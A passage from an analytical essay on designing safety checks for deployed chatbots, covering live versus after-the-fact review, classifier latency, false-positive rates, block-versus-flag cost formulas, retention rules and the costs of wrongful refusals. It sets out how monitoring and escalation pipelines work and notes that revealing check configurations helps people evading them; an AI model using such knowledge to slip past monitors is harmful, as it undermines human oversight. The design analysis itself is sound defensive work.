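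There is also a moral argument for acting later. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, describe prevention beforehand as a form of censorship, whereas punishment afterwards censures something a person has done. For chatbots, this argument is strongest against blocking prompts, because a person wrote them. It is weaker against blocking answers, which a machine wrote, although a blocked answer still keeps information from the person who asked.

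Neither precedent fits a chat answer exactly. An intrusion often has several steps, so an alarm after the first can prevent the rest. Removing a public post after an hour may still keep it from most of its potential readers. A private answer usually has one reader, who finishes it in a minute or two. If that answer contains the wrong dose, a review the next morning can protect other customers, and perhaps the same customer later, but it can't undo the harm if she has already followed the advice.

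### The privacy objection

A log that helps a reviewer find an attacker also contains everyone else's conversations. The pharmacy's log would include questions about pregnancy, depression and drug use, nearly all from people who have done nothing wrong. Reviewing conversations across weeks requires storing them, whereas a live check can discard the text as soon as it has classified it.

This became a commercial dispute in 2026. Since June 9, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business,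 especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic first responded by limiting access, so that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. That didn't satisfy many customers in regulated industries. Some work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and they told the company that any human reviewer had to be one of their own people.

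Anthropic and OpenAI then both proposed moving the log. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August 2026, leaves the data on the customer's systems or stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the prompts and answers. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep the data in the customer's own cloud account, where software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags to the customer's staff.

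Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, presented the change as a retreat under pressure from business customers. The retreat is only partial, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists the newer Fable 5.2 among the models that require 30 days of storage unless the company expressly authorises an exception, and Anthropic is introducing the replacement in phases from fall 2026.

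These designs suit a bank that can't let an outsider hold its records. They do less for a person who would rather nobody kept the conversation, because a log still exists. They are also for business customers, and OpenAI's leaves its consumer plans unchanged. Sending the flags to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's password, but if the customer is misusing the model, the warning goes to the wrong people. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the system would handle that case.

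Privacy can therefore be a reason to block more in real time, as OpenAI does for customers whose data it doesn't keep.

### What each layer has to carry

The largest developers combine more than one view. Anthropic trains its models to refuse, runs live classifiers on prompts and answers, and reviews stored conversations. OpenAI's 2026 account of its preparations for the Astra model lists better-trained refusals, added protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity.

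They also vary how much they rely on live blocks or monitoring depending on the user. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain live blocks because legitimate research can resemble weapons work. It continues to monitor these organisations and reserves the right to restore the blocks. OpenAI relies more on live blocks for users it suspects.

The practical dispute is over what an operator may leave to each layer. The pharmacy could screen prompts, run a parallel check and have a pharmacist read a sample of conversations every Friday. It would still have to decide whether the Friday review justifies sending advice about doses before any check has approved it. Anthropic acknowledges a limit of this sort in its own system, which protects less well against threats that require only a small amount of guidance.

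That decision depends partly on several questions of fact. If a held answer reaches the screen almost as quickly as a streamed one, the main reason for showing answers before they have been checked disappears. If output checks wrongly stop many harmless answers, operators have a reason to flag answers instead of blocking them, provided that somebody reads the flags. Prompt checks can be the main safeguard only if most threats are visible in the prompt, rather than in the answer or across a series of conversations. Checking an answer in pieces works only if a classifier can recognise a harmful answer before it is finished. The claim that review is a safeguard in its own right depends on whether finding misuse hours or weeks later has prevented further harm.

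## The delay an output check adds and what users lose by it

AWS and Microsoft both present the parallel check as the option that adds no delay. The time it saves depends mostly on how much text the software would otherwise collect before each check, because the check itself often takes less than a tenth of a second.

### Where the time goes

Holding output for a check delays the text because the software has to collect enough of the answer to judge, exchange messages with the classifier over a network, and wait while the classifier runs.

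Running the classifier is usually quick. The model described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes a single token for allow or block. In its developers' tests, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on load, and nine in ten calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 milliseconds for text. That system writes its verdict before its explanation, so the software can act as soon as it has the verdict. An operator that asks a large general-purpose model to judge each answer will wait longer, perhaps seconds.

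Persona Guardrail's times exclude network delay, which depends on the distance between the classifier and the model. A classifier in the same building as the model adds very little delay, while one on another continent can add a tenth of a second or more.

Collecting the text tends to be the slowest part of an output check. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens where a check needs context and 128 where speed matters more. A model writing 80 tokens a second takes 1.6 seconds to produce 128 tokens and 2.5 seconds to produce 200, many times longer than a small classifier takes to check them.

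Letting the model keep writing during the check removes some of this delay. Yu and colleagues simulated answers averaging 160 tokens, with 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each. Pausing the model for every check delayed the end of the answer by 576 milliseconds. When the model wrote the next chunk during each check, only the last check added time, so the delay fell to 36 milliseconds. It stayed there at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320, the model finished each chunk slightly before the classifier finished checking the previous one, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These totals leave out the wait for the first chunk to fill, which readers notice and overlapping can't remove.

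Checking every token nearly eliminates that wait, but the classifier then has to keep pace with the model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each token while the model writes the next, taking about 22 milliseconds per token. A model writing 80 tokens a second produces one every 12.5 milliseconds, so this classifier would fall behind. Kavumba and colleagues explain that text then appears at roughly the classifier's speed, which here would be about 45 tokens a second, still far faster than people read.

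An input check avoids most of these problems. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the check can run while the request waits in the queue and the model processes the prompt. The software only has to hold the first token until the verdict arrives. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a model with no safety check took 104 milliseconds to produce its first token after a 1,000-token prompt, so a 65-millisecond input check would have finished before that token was ready. After a 128-token prompt the model took 25 milliseconds, so the same check would have added about 40. The drawback is that computation is wasted when the check blocks a prompt the model has already started to process.

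### A worked example

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, at 80 tokens a second. If the software holds the first *n* tokens, the model writes *v* tokens a second and the check takes *c* seconds including the network, the customer waits longer for the first word by about

$$\text{extra wait} \approx \frac{n}{v} + c$$

If a model generates 80 tokens per second and a check takes 0.1 seconds, holding a whole 400-token answer for the check adds 5.1 seconds (400/80 + 0.1). Holding chunks of 50 tokens instead adds about 0.7 seconds (50/80 + 0.1).

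Checking the later chunks doesn't delay the customer, because she reads much more slowly than the model writes. At 250 words a minute, she reads about 5.5 tokens a second. That speed is a reasonable assumption, since *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicts an average of 233 milliseconds per word for text written by AI, or 257 words a minute. She needs nine seconds to read the first chunk, and the second arrives about 0.6 seconds after the first. By the time the last chunk has passed its check, she is only halfway through the first. She finishes reading after a little over 70 seconds, 0.7 seconds later than without any check.

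Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Andes*, turned this reasoning into a score for software that shares a busy server among many users. They start from the view that text arriving faster than someone can read it does not improve the experience. Their score compares the moment a user actually reads each token with the moment the user would ideally have read it:

$$\text{QoE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(T_i^{\text{actual}} - T_i^{\text{ideal}}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(T_n^{\text{actual}} - T_i^{\text{ideal}}\right)}$$

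QoE stands for quality of experience, *T* is the time at which the user reads a token, and *n* is now the number of tokens in the whole answer. The score ranges from 0 for an answer that never arrives to 1 for an answer with no delay. Delaying an early token lowers the score a lot because it also delays every token after it.

In their tests, Liu and colleagues set the ideal time for the first token at 1.3 seconds. If the pharmacy's model normally starts after half a second, checking the answer in 50-token chunks puts the first words on the screen after about 1.2 seconds, and the answer scores a perfect 1. Holding the whole answer delays the first words until 5.6 seconds and lowers the score to about 0.89. But the 1.3-second target comes from Google's advice on loading web pages, and the formula reflects the researchers' idea of a good experience, not user ratings.

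### When the sums fail

The example assumes a fast model, a quick check, small chunks and a person who reads from the top. Changing one assumption at a time gives these extra waits for the first word:

| What changes | Whole answer held | Chunks held |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| The answer has only 40 tokens | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| The answer has 2,000 tokens | 25.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
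| Each chunk has 200 tokens | 5.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| The check takes 2 seconds | 7.0 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| The model writes 11 tokens a second | 36.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

An output check delays long answers much more than short ones if the software holds the whole answer, but length makes almost no difference if it holds one chunk at a time. An operator could reasonably hold a two-line answer whole and release a long one in pieces.

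Checking output in chunks is most awkward when the model is slow. The figure of 11 tokens a second is realistic for an overloaded server. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 11.2 when they replayed an hour of real traffic through a common serving program. At 11 tokens a second, the first chunk takes four and a half seconds to fill, but the text rarely stalls after it starts because the model still writes faster than most people read. The same users had already waited an average of 10.4 seconds for the model's first token, mostly in the queue, so they would have found the service slow even without a check.

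Only the first chunk affects the initial wait, so it can be smaller than the rest. At the original 80 tokens a second, the software could check 20 tokens, show them after about 0.35 seconds, and then check 200 at a time. The customer needs 3.6 seconds to read the first 20, and the next 200 are ready before she finishes. But the check would have very little context for the first 20.

Some people read much faster than 250 words a minute. For *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, Xiao and Yang (2025) recruited 200 native English speakers to adjust the speed of streamed passages until it felt comfortable. A stream of about 13 words, or 17.5 tokens, a second matched or exceeded the comfortable speed in 95 percent of cases. The researchers excluded participants who always asked for more speed, which removed inattentive people but perhaps also some impatient ones. Even at 17.5 tokens a second, a reader needs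 nearly three seconds for a 50-token chunk that the model writes in 0.6 seconds.

A customer who skips straight to the dose in the last line, however, has to wait for the model to finish. Streaming therefore saves her almost no time, and a check adds only the tenth of a second it takes to run.

### What experiments on waiting have found

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of holding text back. In it, 240 people in the United States used a chatbot based on GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first token, then streamed at a fixed 25 tokens a second. People with longer waits sent about as many prompts as the others and copied text about as often. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more thoughtful, with scores on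 a seven-point scale of 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

About a quarter of those in the 2-second groups noticed a delay, compared with two thirds at 9 seconds and four fifths at 20. Of the 140 people who noticed one, 45 percent wrote that it made little or no difference and 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 7 percent described it as frustrating, anxiety-inducing or disruptive. These results suggest that an extra 0.7 seconds would do little harm and perhaps that 5 seconds would be tolerable. But the participants were paid to finish three tasks, so they had a reason to wait that a pharmacy's customer doesn't have.

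People who are free to leave seem to mind long waits. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. To separate the effect of waiting from that of a difficult question, they compared answers of similar length from the same model and used days when congestion slowed some models more than others. The average chance of a follow-up question was 23.1 percent, and each doubling of the wait reduced it by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were close to a minute or longer. In the rest, where typical waits were 10 to 40 seconds, the rate hardly changed.

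Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of everyday conversations. The median reply took 6 seconds. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, the share of users who sent another message was 1.4 percentage points lower in the next tenth and 2.2 points lower in the slowest, so most of the drop came between the two fastest tenths. Short delays may therefore matter more in ordinary use than on a comparison site. For the newer models in the collection, however, the comparison based on congestion showed no clear effect. Users may also stop because the answer was good enough.

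Both of these comparisons measure the time until the answer is complete. Holding an answer back barely changes that time, since the model finishes writing when it would have anyway. But the user has nothing to read in the meantime, and studying congestion on a streaming site can't isolate the effect of that.

Another part of the same study offers a closer comparison. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer, which filled the screen in a fraction of a second, instead of streaming a new one. Voters judged 265 texts in both forms. These texts won 57 percent of decisive votes when streamed and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. Voters were more likely to call the replayed version superficial or incorrect, although the wording was identical.

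If that penalty applies elsewhere, holding a whole answer and then displaying it in one block may make the answer itself look worse, in addition to delaying it by five seconds. The effect may be smaller at the pharmacy, because a replay on compar:IA often appeared beside an answer that was still being written, and the penalty shrank when both answers were replays. The replays also appeared almost instantly, whereas a held answer follows a visible wait that users might take for thinking.

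The speed at which text appears also affects how readers experience it. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool that added text at different speeds. Participants found 600 words a minute, or about 13 tokens a second, more comfortable to read than 160 or 6,000, and rated the text slightly higher at that speed. The fastest setting was close to the speed of a current model. Software that receives a checked chunk can therefore show it word by word at a readable pace, and in the worked example the next chunk would arrive long before the software finished displaying the current one.

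### Evidence from web pages

Much of the advice about delay predates chatbots. Tan and colleagues trace the usual thresholds to earlier research on computer systems: a response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within 1 second preserves the user's train of thought, and attention drifts after 10 seconds. They also cite work on web search, where people notice delays above roughly a second and prefer the faster page even if the content is identical. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which slow web pages reduced users' performance and their intention to return.

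By these standards, 0.7 seconds is acceptable and 5 seconds is poor. But people expect a chatbot to compose its answer, whereas they expect a link to open a page that already exists. Tan and colleagues' experiment found higher ratings after 9 seconds, which would be surprising for a search engine. People may tolerate delays less in spoken conversation than in text. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most of the 54 participants preferred agents that replied after 1.5 seconds and disliked those that took 6.5.

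### What developers complain about

Developers' forums contain many complaints about slow streams, but these complaints are weaker evidence than the experiments. People rarely post about smooth streams, and those who complain often guess at the cause.

Users of Azure complain that streamed text arrives in large chunks. Vercel's troubleshooting page describes the stream as "slow and in big chunks" and relays the advice to switch to the parallel filter. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *In GPT4 streamed responses all chunks come in a single batch*, one developer blames Azure's standard filter and says the batching stops with the parallel one. This is consistent with Microsoft's default of checking text in chunks before releasing it.

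The filter doesn't always cause uneven streaming, though. 김세형's *Azure GPT4o stream sends chunks at once in a short time* (2024) reports bursts of text separated by gaps of one or two seconds and calls the service unusable for a chatbot. Turning off the content filter did not help, but moving to a different tier of Azure's traffic-management service did. *Problems with Azure Assistant API* (2025) reports that the whole answer still arrived in one piece with the parallel filter already selected. Developers should confirm that a safety check is causing the uneven streaming before they weaken it.

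A reply in another thread, *How does Azure gpt vs Open AI gpt has such latency difference?*, estimates that Azure's default moderation adds 100 to 300 milliseconds before the first token, but offers no measurements. If the estimate is roughly right, the complaints are more about jerky text than about lost time. Vercel addresses the jerkiness with a function that releases the lumps of text one word at a time, and it works with the cautious filter left on.

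### Long pauses and answers that nobody reads as they arrive

Reasoning models work through a problem before they start their answer. Tan and colleagues chose 20 seconds as their longest delay partly because it is realistic for such models. An output check can't run during that pause, as an input check can, because there is no answer to examine yet. But after a 20-second pause, holding 50-token chunks adds only 0.7 seconds, or about 4 percent, to the wait, which a customer is unlikely to notice. Holding the whole 400-token answer makes the wait about 25 percent longer.

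If the application shows the model's reasoning during the pause, the customer has something to read almost immediately. The operator then has to decide whether to check the reasoning as well, and recalculate the delay from the first word of the reasoning.

Programs that use an answer only when it is complete lose the least when an output check prevents streaming. A script that asks a model for a table of stock levels can't use half a table. Microsoft points out that streaming doesn't shorten the time to receive all the tokens, so such a program gains nothing from it. Xiao and Yang exclude code generation and data processing from their work on reading pace because people using a model for those tasks mostly want the finished result quickly.

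For these programs, a single check at the end adds 0.1 seconds to a five-second answer, or 2 percent. Twenty such requests run one after another would take 102 seconds instead of 100. A check that slows the writing itself adds more delay. With the *ADTGuard* safeguard running, an answer of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, an increase of about 12 percent. A person would still be reading the opening paragraphs during the extra 2.4 seconds, but a program would have to wait for the answer to finish.

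### How much delay explains

Delay is a good reason not to hold a long answer until it is complete. Five seconds of blank screen is noticeable, 25 seconds may drive people away, and the text may make a worse impression when it appears all at once. Some products nevertheless offer no option between holding the whole answer and leaving it unchecked. According to F5's *Streaming support*, the company's security gateway collects the full response from the model even when the application has requested a stream, and the user sees nothing until the process is complete. A separate scanning service returns the original chunks. An operator of a product that holds the full response might drop the output check because of the delay, when the problem is how much text the product holds.

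Delay is a much weaker reason for showing unchecked text when a fast classifier can judge the answer in pieces. It is a stronger reason if the classifier needs several hundred tokens of context, or if the server is so busy that even a small chunk fills slowly. Microsoft provides a measurement of the time from the prompt to the first chunk, so a customer can run the same questions under both filter settings and compare the delays. Without that comparison, an operator may reject a check as too slow when it adds only a fifth of a second.

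A parallel check also benefits from how slowly people read. In the earlier exposure example, a wrong dose appears at token 200 and the parallel check stops the stream at token 300. At 80 tokens a second, that is 3.75 seconds after the answer began, and the customer has read only about 20 tokens. She would need another half minute at her normal pace to reach the dose, so if the application removes the text immediately, she will probably never see it. For someone who reads in order at a normal pace, a parallel check with reliable withdrawal can therefore protect almost as well as held chunks, and it saves 0.7 seconds. It fails if the customer skips ahead to the dose, if the application never removes the text, or if someone is copying the answer as it arrives.

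## The cost of a wrong block against the cost of a wrong flag

When a safety check blocks a harmless exchange, the user loses an answer, whereas a wrong flag may lead someone to spend time reading a private conversation that contains nothing wrong. Seriously harmful exchanges are rare, so even a very accurate check can block or flag far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones.

### Why most alarms are false

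Suppose an assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day, each a prompt and its answer. Of these, 100 are harmful, and a check catches 90. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives real false positive rates of 0.05 percent for the company's newer classifiers and 0.38 percent for the first generation.

At 0.05 percent, the check stops about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day along with the 90 harmful ones, so under 2 percent of its blocks are right. At 0.38 percent it stops about 38,000 harmless exchanges, and only one block in about 420 is right. In general,

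$$\text{share of blocks that are right} = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *t* is the share of those that the check catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Catching more of the harmful exchanges barely helps. If the check caught all 100, the share would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. For half the blocks to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009 percent, or one mistake in 111,000 harmless exchanges.

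Checking only suspicious traffic helps much more. If the 100 harmful exchanges all came from suspicious accounts that sent 10,000 exchanges in total, the same check, at a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, would stop 90 harmful exchanges and about 5 harmless ones. This supports OpenAI's practice of holding answers mainly for users it already suspects. In practice, the check would stop more harmless exchanges than this, because harmless messages from suspicious accounts probably look more like harmful ones than ordinary messages do.

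A check may be worth keeping even if only a small share of its blocks are correct. If it wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of harmless messages, a person who sends 20 of them a day would meet a wrong block about once every 100 days. At 0.38 percent, it would be about once a fortnight. These are averages, and a chemistry teacher would probably meet far more wrong blocks than someone planning a holiday. Whether the check is worth keeping depends on how much harm a wrong block does and how much a correct one prevents.

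### When to block and when to flag

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *H* the size of the harm and *B* the cost of a wrong block. Blocking prevents harm worth *pH* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average, so it is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

This assumes that the block prevents all the harm, as it can with a prompt or an answer that hasn't been shown yet. If the answer is already on the screen, *H* should include only the harm that the block can still prevent.

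A review costs *R* whether or not the exchange turns out to be harmful. It helps only if the exchange is harmful, the review leads to action, and some of the harm has yet to happen. If *a* is the chance that reviewing a harmful exchange leads to action, and *s* is the share of harm still to come, flagging is worthwhile when

$$p\,a\,s\,H > R, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{R}{a\,s\,H}$$

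Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a harmful exchange does $1,000 of damage, a wrong block costs $20 in annoyance and lost business, and a review costs $2 in staff time. Suppose also that half of the reviews of harmful exchanges lead to action, in time to prevent half of the harm. Blocking is then worthwhile when the probability that an exchange is harmful is above about 2 percent, and flagging is worthwhile above 0.8 percent.

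An exchange with a 1 percent chance of being harmful is worth reviewing but not blocking. Blocking it would prevent $10 of harm on average but cost $19.80 in wrong blocks. Reviewing it would prevent $2.50 of harm on average and cost $2.

At the same costs, blocking all 5,090 daily alarms at the 0.05 percent rate would prevent $90,000 of harm and cost $100,000. Suppose the 190 alarms with the highest scores include 40 of the harmful exchanges, and the other 4,900 include 50. Blocking only the top 190 would gain $37,000 after subtracting the cost of 150 wrong blocks. The other 4,900 each have about a 1 percent chance of being harmful, so blocking them would lose $47,000, while reviewing them would gain $2,700. An operator could therefore block the first group and flag the second, using the same classifier with two thresholds.

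With the less accurate check, neither blocking nor reviewing every alarm is worthwhile at these costs. Blocking would cost $760,000 to prevent $90,000 of harm, and reviewing would cost about $76,000 to prevent $22,500. If the harm were $1 million per exchange, blocking would be worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm was correct exceeded 0.002 percent, and even the less accurate check's alarms would easily exceed that. An operator worried about weapons can therefore reasonably accept many more wrong blocks than one worried about rude language.

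The *p* in these formulas has to be a probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of exchanges with that score are harmful. An operator can estimate the probability by running the check in detect-only mode, reading a sample of alarms from each range of scores, and calculating the share that are correct.

Each threshold is the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing, so an exchange just above both may still be better flagged than blocked. At a probability of 2 percent, blocking gains 40 cents on average and reviewing gains $3. Blocking becomes the better choice at about 2.3 percent.

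### When little harm is left to prevent

The case for flagging weakens quickly as *s* falls. With the other costs unchanged, the probability needed to justify a review rises like this:

| Share of harm still to come | Review is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.4 percent |
| One half | 0.8 percent |
| One fifth | 2 percent |
| One tenth | 4 percent |
| One hundredth | 40 percent |
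| Less than 0.4 percent | Never |

A review needs stronger evidence than a block does once less than about a fifth of the harm can still be prevented. If only a tenth can still be prevented, an exchange with a 3 percent chance of being harmful is worth blocking beforehand but not worth reading afterwards. At the pharmacy, a flag read on Friday can do almost nothing for a child who was given the wrong dose on Monday. But a flag on the first day of a long weapons project may prevent a lot of harm.

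The formula also leaves out the benefit to later customers when a review exposes a fault. For a common fault, that benefit could exceed the harm done in the original exchange. This is a reason to review a sample of answers regularly, but it doesn't require anyone to read every flag.

### What a wrong block costs

User studies suggest that people dislike refusals a good deal, although none of them estimates *B*. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine having an innocent motive for some chatbot requests and a malicious one for others. The participants then gave 3,840 ratings to prepared responses that ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer.

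Flat refusals did worst, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Explaining the refusal helped somewhat. The best alternative to a full answer was partial compliance, which means giving general information without details that someone could act on. It cut the negative effect by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings. People preferred a full answer even when imagining a malicious purpose, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a block was right.

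*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with wrong answers. Its 599 participants each read 18 questions with prepared responses, which included zero, two or four refusals depending on the group. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5.

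A short explanation raised that score to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but the improvement was not statistically significant when they were frequent. Refusing some questions also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate to users.

These experiments probably exaggerate the harm of one wrong block in a well-tuned system. Two refusals in 18 is 11 percent, more than 200 times the 0.05 percent rate. But Nahar and colleagues' refusals gave missing or conflicting information as the reason, whereas a safety block may imply that the user did something wrong, which could upset them more. Nahar and colleagues cite separate work by Pasch, which found that users substantially penalized a model when it refused on ethical grounds.

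Users may not learn why a safety check blocked their prompt. Kong advises customers to show people outside the organisation its less informative error messages, because detailed ones reveal how the checks are configured. Knowing which rule the software applied would help honest users, but also people trying to get around it.

Anthropic reworked its classifiers partly because the first prototype refused too many harmless requests. That prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but it also used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic acknowledged that such a system might not be practical to deploy. The 0.38 percent figure comes from the reworked version.

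How an answer that breaks off halfway affects trust is less clear, because both experiments used complete responses. Zheng and colleagues' participants responded well to partial compliance, but a partial answer written to be harmless reads very differently from one that stops in the middle of a list. The participants' ratings depended most on whether the response matched what they expected. An answer that begins normally leads people to expect the rest, so cutting it off could easily annoy them more than refusing at the start.

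An interruption can also do harm beyond the missing text. A customer who has read three of five steps may act on an incomplete procedure, and in Anthropic's system the developer has to repair the conversation before it can continue. It therefore makes sense to assume a larger *B* for a stream cut short than for a prompt rejected before the answer starts, and to require stronger evidence before stopping a stream.

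### What a review costs

Users don't see a wrong flag, but a reviewer still has to read it. At three minutes each, 5,090 flags a day would take about 255 hours to read, or a full shift for 32 people. At the 0.38 percent rate, it would take nearly 240 people. Three minutes is an assumption, and the real time would depend on the length of the conversation and the expertise required.

A reviewer with the smaller pile would find roughly three harmful exchanges in a shift and clear about 157 harmless ones. With the larger pile, the reviewer would find a harmful exchange about once every two or three days. A person doing that work may start clearing flags out of habit. If so, both *a* and the accuracy of the check fall, and each drop weakens the case for flagging.

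Human reviewers remain useful as automated review improves because, according to Anthropic, they can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. This matters when a flag could lead to an account being closed, since a wrong closure may do far more harm than a wrong block. The formula for flagging leaves out that harm, so an operator whose reviewers sometimes punish innocent people should add the expected harm to *R*.

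The cost of a review, *R*, should also include the loss of privacy, since most of the conversations a reviewer reads will be innocent. If the operator values each intrusion at only $5, the cost of a review in the earlier example rises from $2 to $7, and the threshold for flagging rises to 2.8 percent, which is above the threshold for blocking. On those figures, an operator who counts the loss of privacy would block more prompts and review fewer conversations.

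Storage affects far more people than review does. For reviewers to read 5,090 conversations, the service has to keep all 10 million for a while, almost 2,000 for every one they read. Some settings store less. Kong's log records which check found a match and in which direction, but includes the text only if the customer turns on another setting. Without the text, the pharmacist would know that an answer had been flagged but would struggle to judge whether the flag was correct.

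### Customers whose conversations nobody keeps

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The law requires OpenAI to report such material, so it keeps the images for manual review. Otherwise, once OpenAI has processed a request, its staff can't review the prompt or answer.

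In the formula, that makes *a* close to zero for a review by the AI company, and no level of suspicion justifies a flag that nobody can investigate. The company has to decide at the time whether to block the exchange or let it pass. If the customer keeps its own copy, it can do the review.

Under its zero-retention arrangements, Anthropic doesn't keep conversations but still stores the results of its safety classifiers, so it can notice an account that is flagged repeatedly. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, an account that sends 2,000 harmless requests should get about one false flag, so ten would look suspicious. But false flags cluster around particular kinds of work. A toxicology laboratory might get ten in an ordinary week, and Anthropic couldn't tell it from a poisoner by the classifier results alone.

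Under a 2026 rule, Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. The rule applied to six models by November 9, according to the company's *Covered Models*. Anthropic then deletes the text automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. When its software flags something, only a small set of approved reviewers can read the conversation, and Anthropic records every access in a log that they can't alter. These limits reduce the loss of privacy from a review, but they must also restrict how many flagged conversations people can read.

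Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models in that group without retention for internal business applications. Anthropic still runs its live classifiers on all their traffic and can withdraw the arrangement.

The permanent replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service's alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, so the customer's security team presumably has to look up the conversation in its own storage to judge whether an alert is right. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data, and its own staff read the alerts. Most of *R* therefore passes to the customer. In return, the reviewers know the business and may recognise a legitimate toxicology project much faster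 than an outsider could.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends the customer the full alert but gives OpenAI only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can choose to share the relevant text in an appeal. This design protects the contents of harmless conversations, but it leaves the customer to correct false alarms.

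### Asking a better check before refusing

An operator can escalate a suspicious exchange instead of refusing it or letting it through for later review. Escalation sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate check, which determines the outcome. A mistake by the first check then uses some computing time and perhaps causes a short wait.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a first check that uses little compute flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 1 percent of the harmless ones. If it blocked everything it flagged, 100,000 people a day would lose harmless answers. Suppose a second, more accurate check examines the flagged exchanges instead, and blocks 90 of the 95 harmful ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves 2,000 wrong blocks a day. The second check examines only about 1 percent of the traffic, so the operator can use a much larger classifier for it than it could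 run on everything.

In Anthropic's newer system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger combination of classifiers for the final decision. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself, Anthropic can let it raise many more false alarms than users would tolerate as refusals. The complete system adds roughly 1 percent to computing costs, compared with 50 percent for an earlier design that used the stronger type of classifier without this first stage.

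The first check is the weak point because the five harmful exchanges it missed in the example never reached the better second check. The second check also has a harder task than its accuracy on ordinary traffic suggests, since every harmless exchange it receives already looked suspicious to the first. If the two checks learned from similar examples, they may also make the same mistakes.

When the first check raises an alarm during a streamed answer, the software could escalate to a second check and pause the answer until that check finishes, instead of cutting it off. A customer who still has 200 unread tokens on the screen might not notice a two-second wait. The pause doesn't remove harmful text that has already appeared, but it prevents more from appearing while the second check runs, and the answer can continue if that check finds the alarm was false.

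The software can also send a suspicious prompt to a safer model, perhaps one that knows less about dangerous subjects or one trained to give only general information. The customer still gets something useful, and the findings on partial compliance suggest many people would prefer that to a refusal. If this cut *B* in the earlier example from $20 to $10, the threshold for intervening would fall from about 2 percent to 1 percent, so the operator could act on weaker suspicions.

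But partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and doesn't tell the user that anything is missing. A customer who asks the pharmacy for the maximum daily dose and receives general advice about painkillers may not realise that the software has withheld the number. A safer model should therefore tell the customer when it leaves something out and direct them to a pharmacist, even if that makes the answer feel a little more like a refusal.

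## Which threats show in the prompt, in the answer or only across conversations

A more accurate classifier or a better threshold helps only if the text being checked contains some sign of the harm. Several common threats leave no sign in the prompt, and a few leave none in any single exchange.

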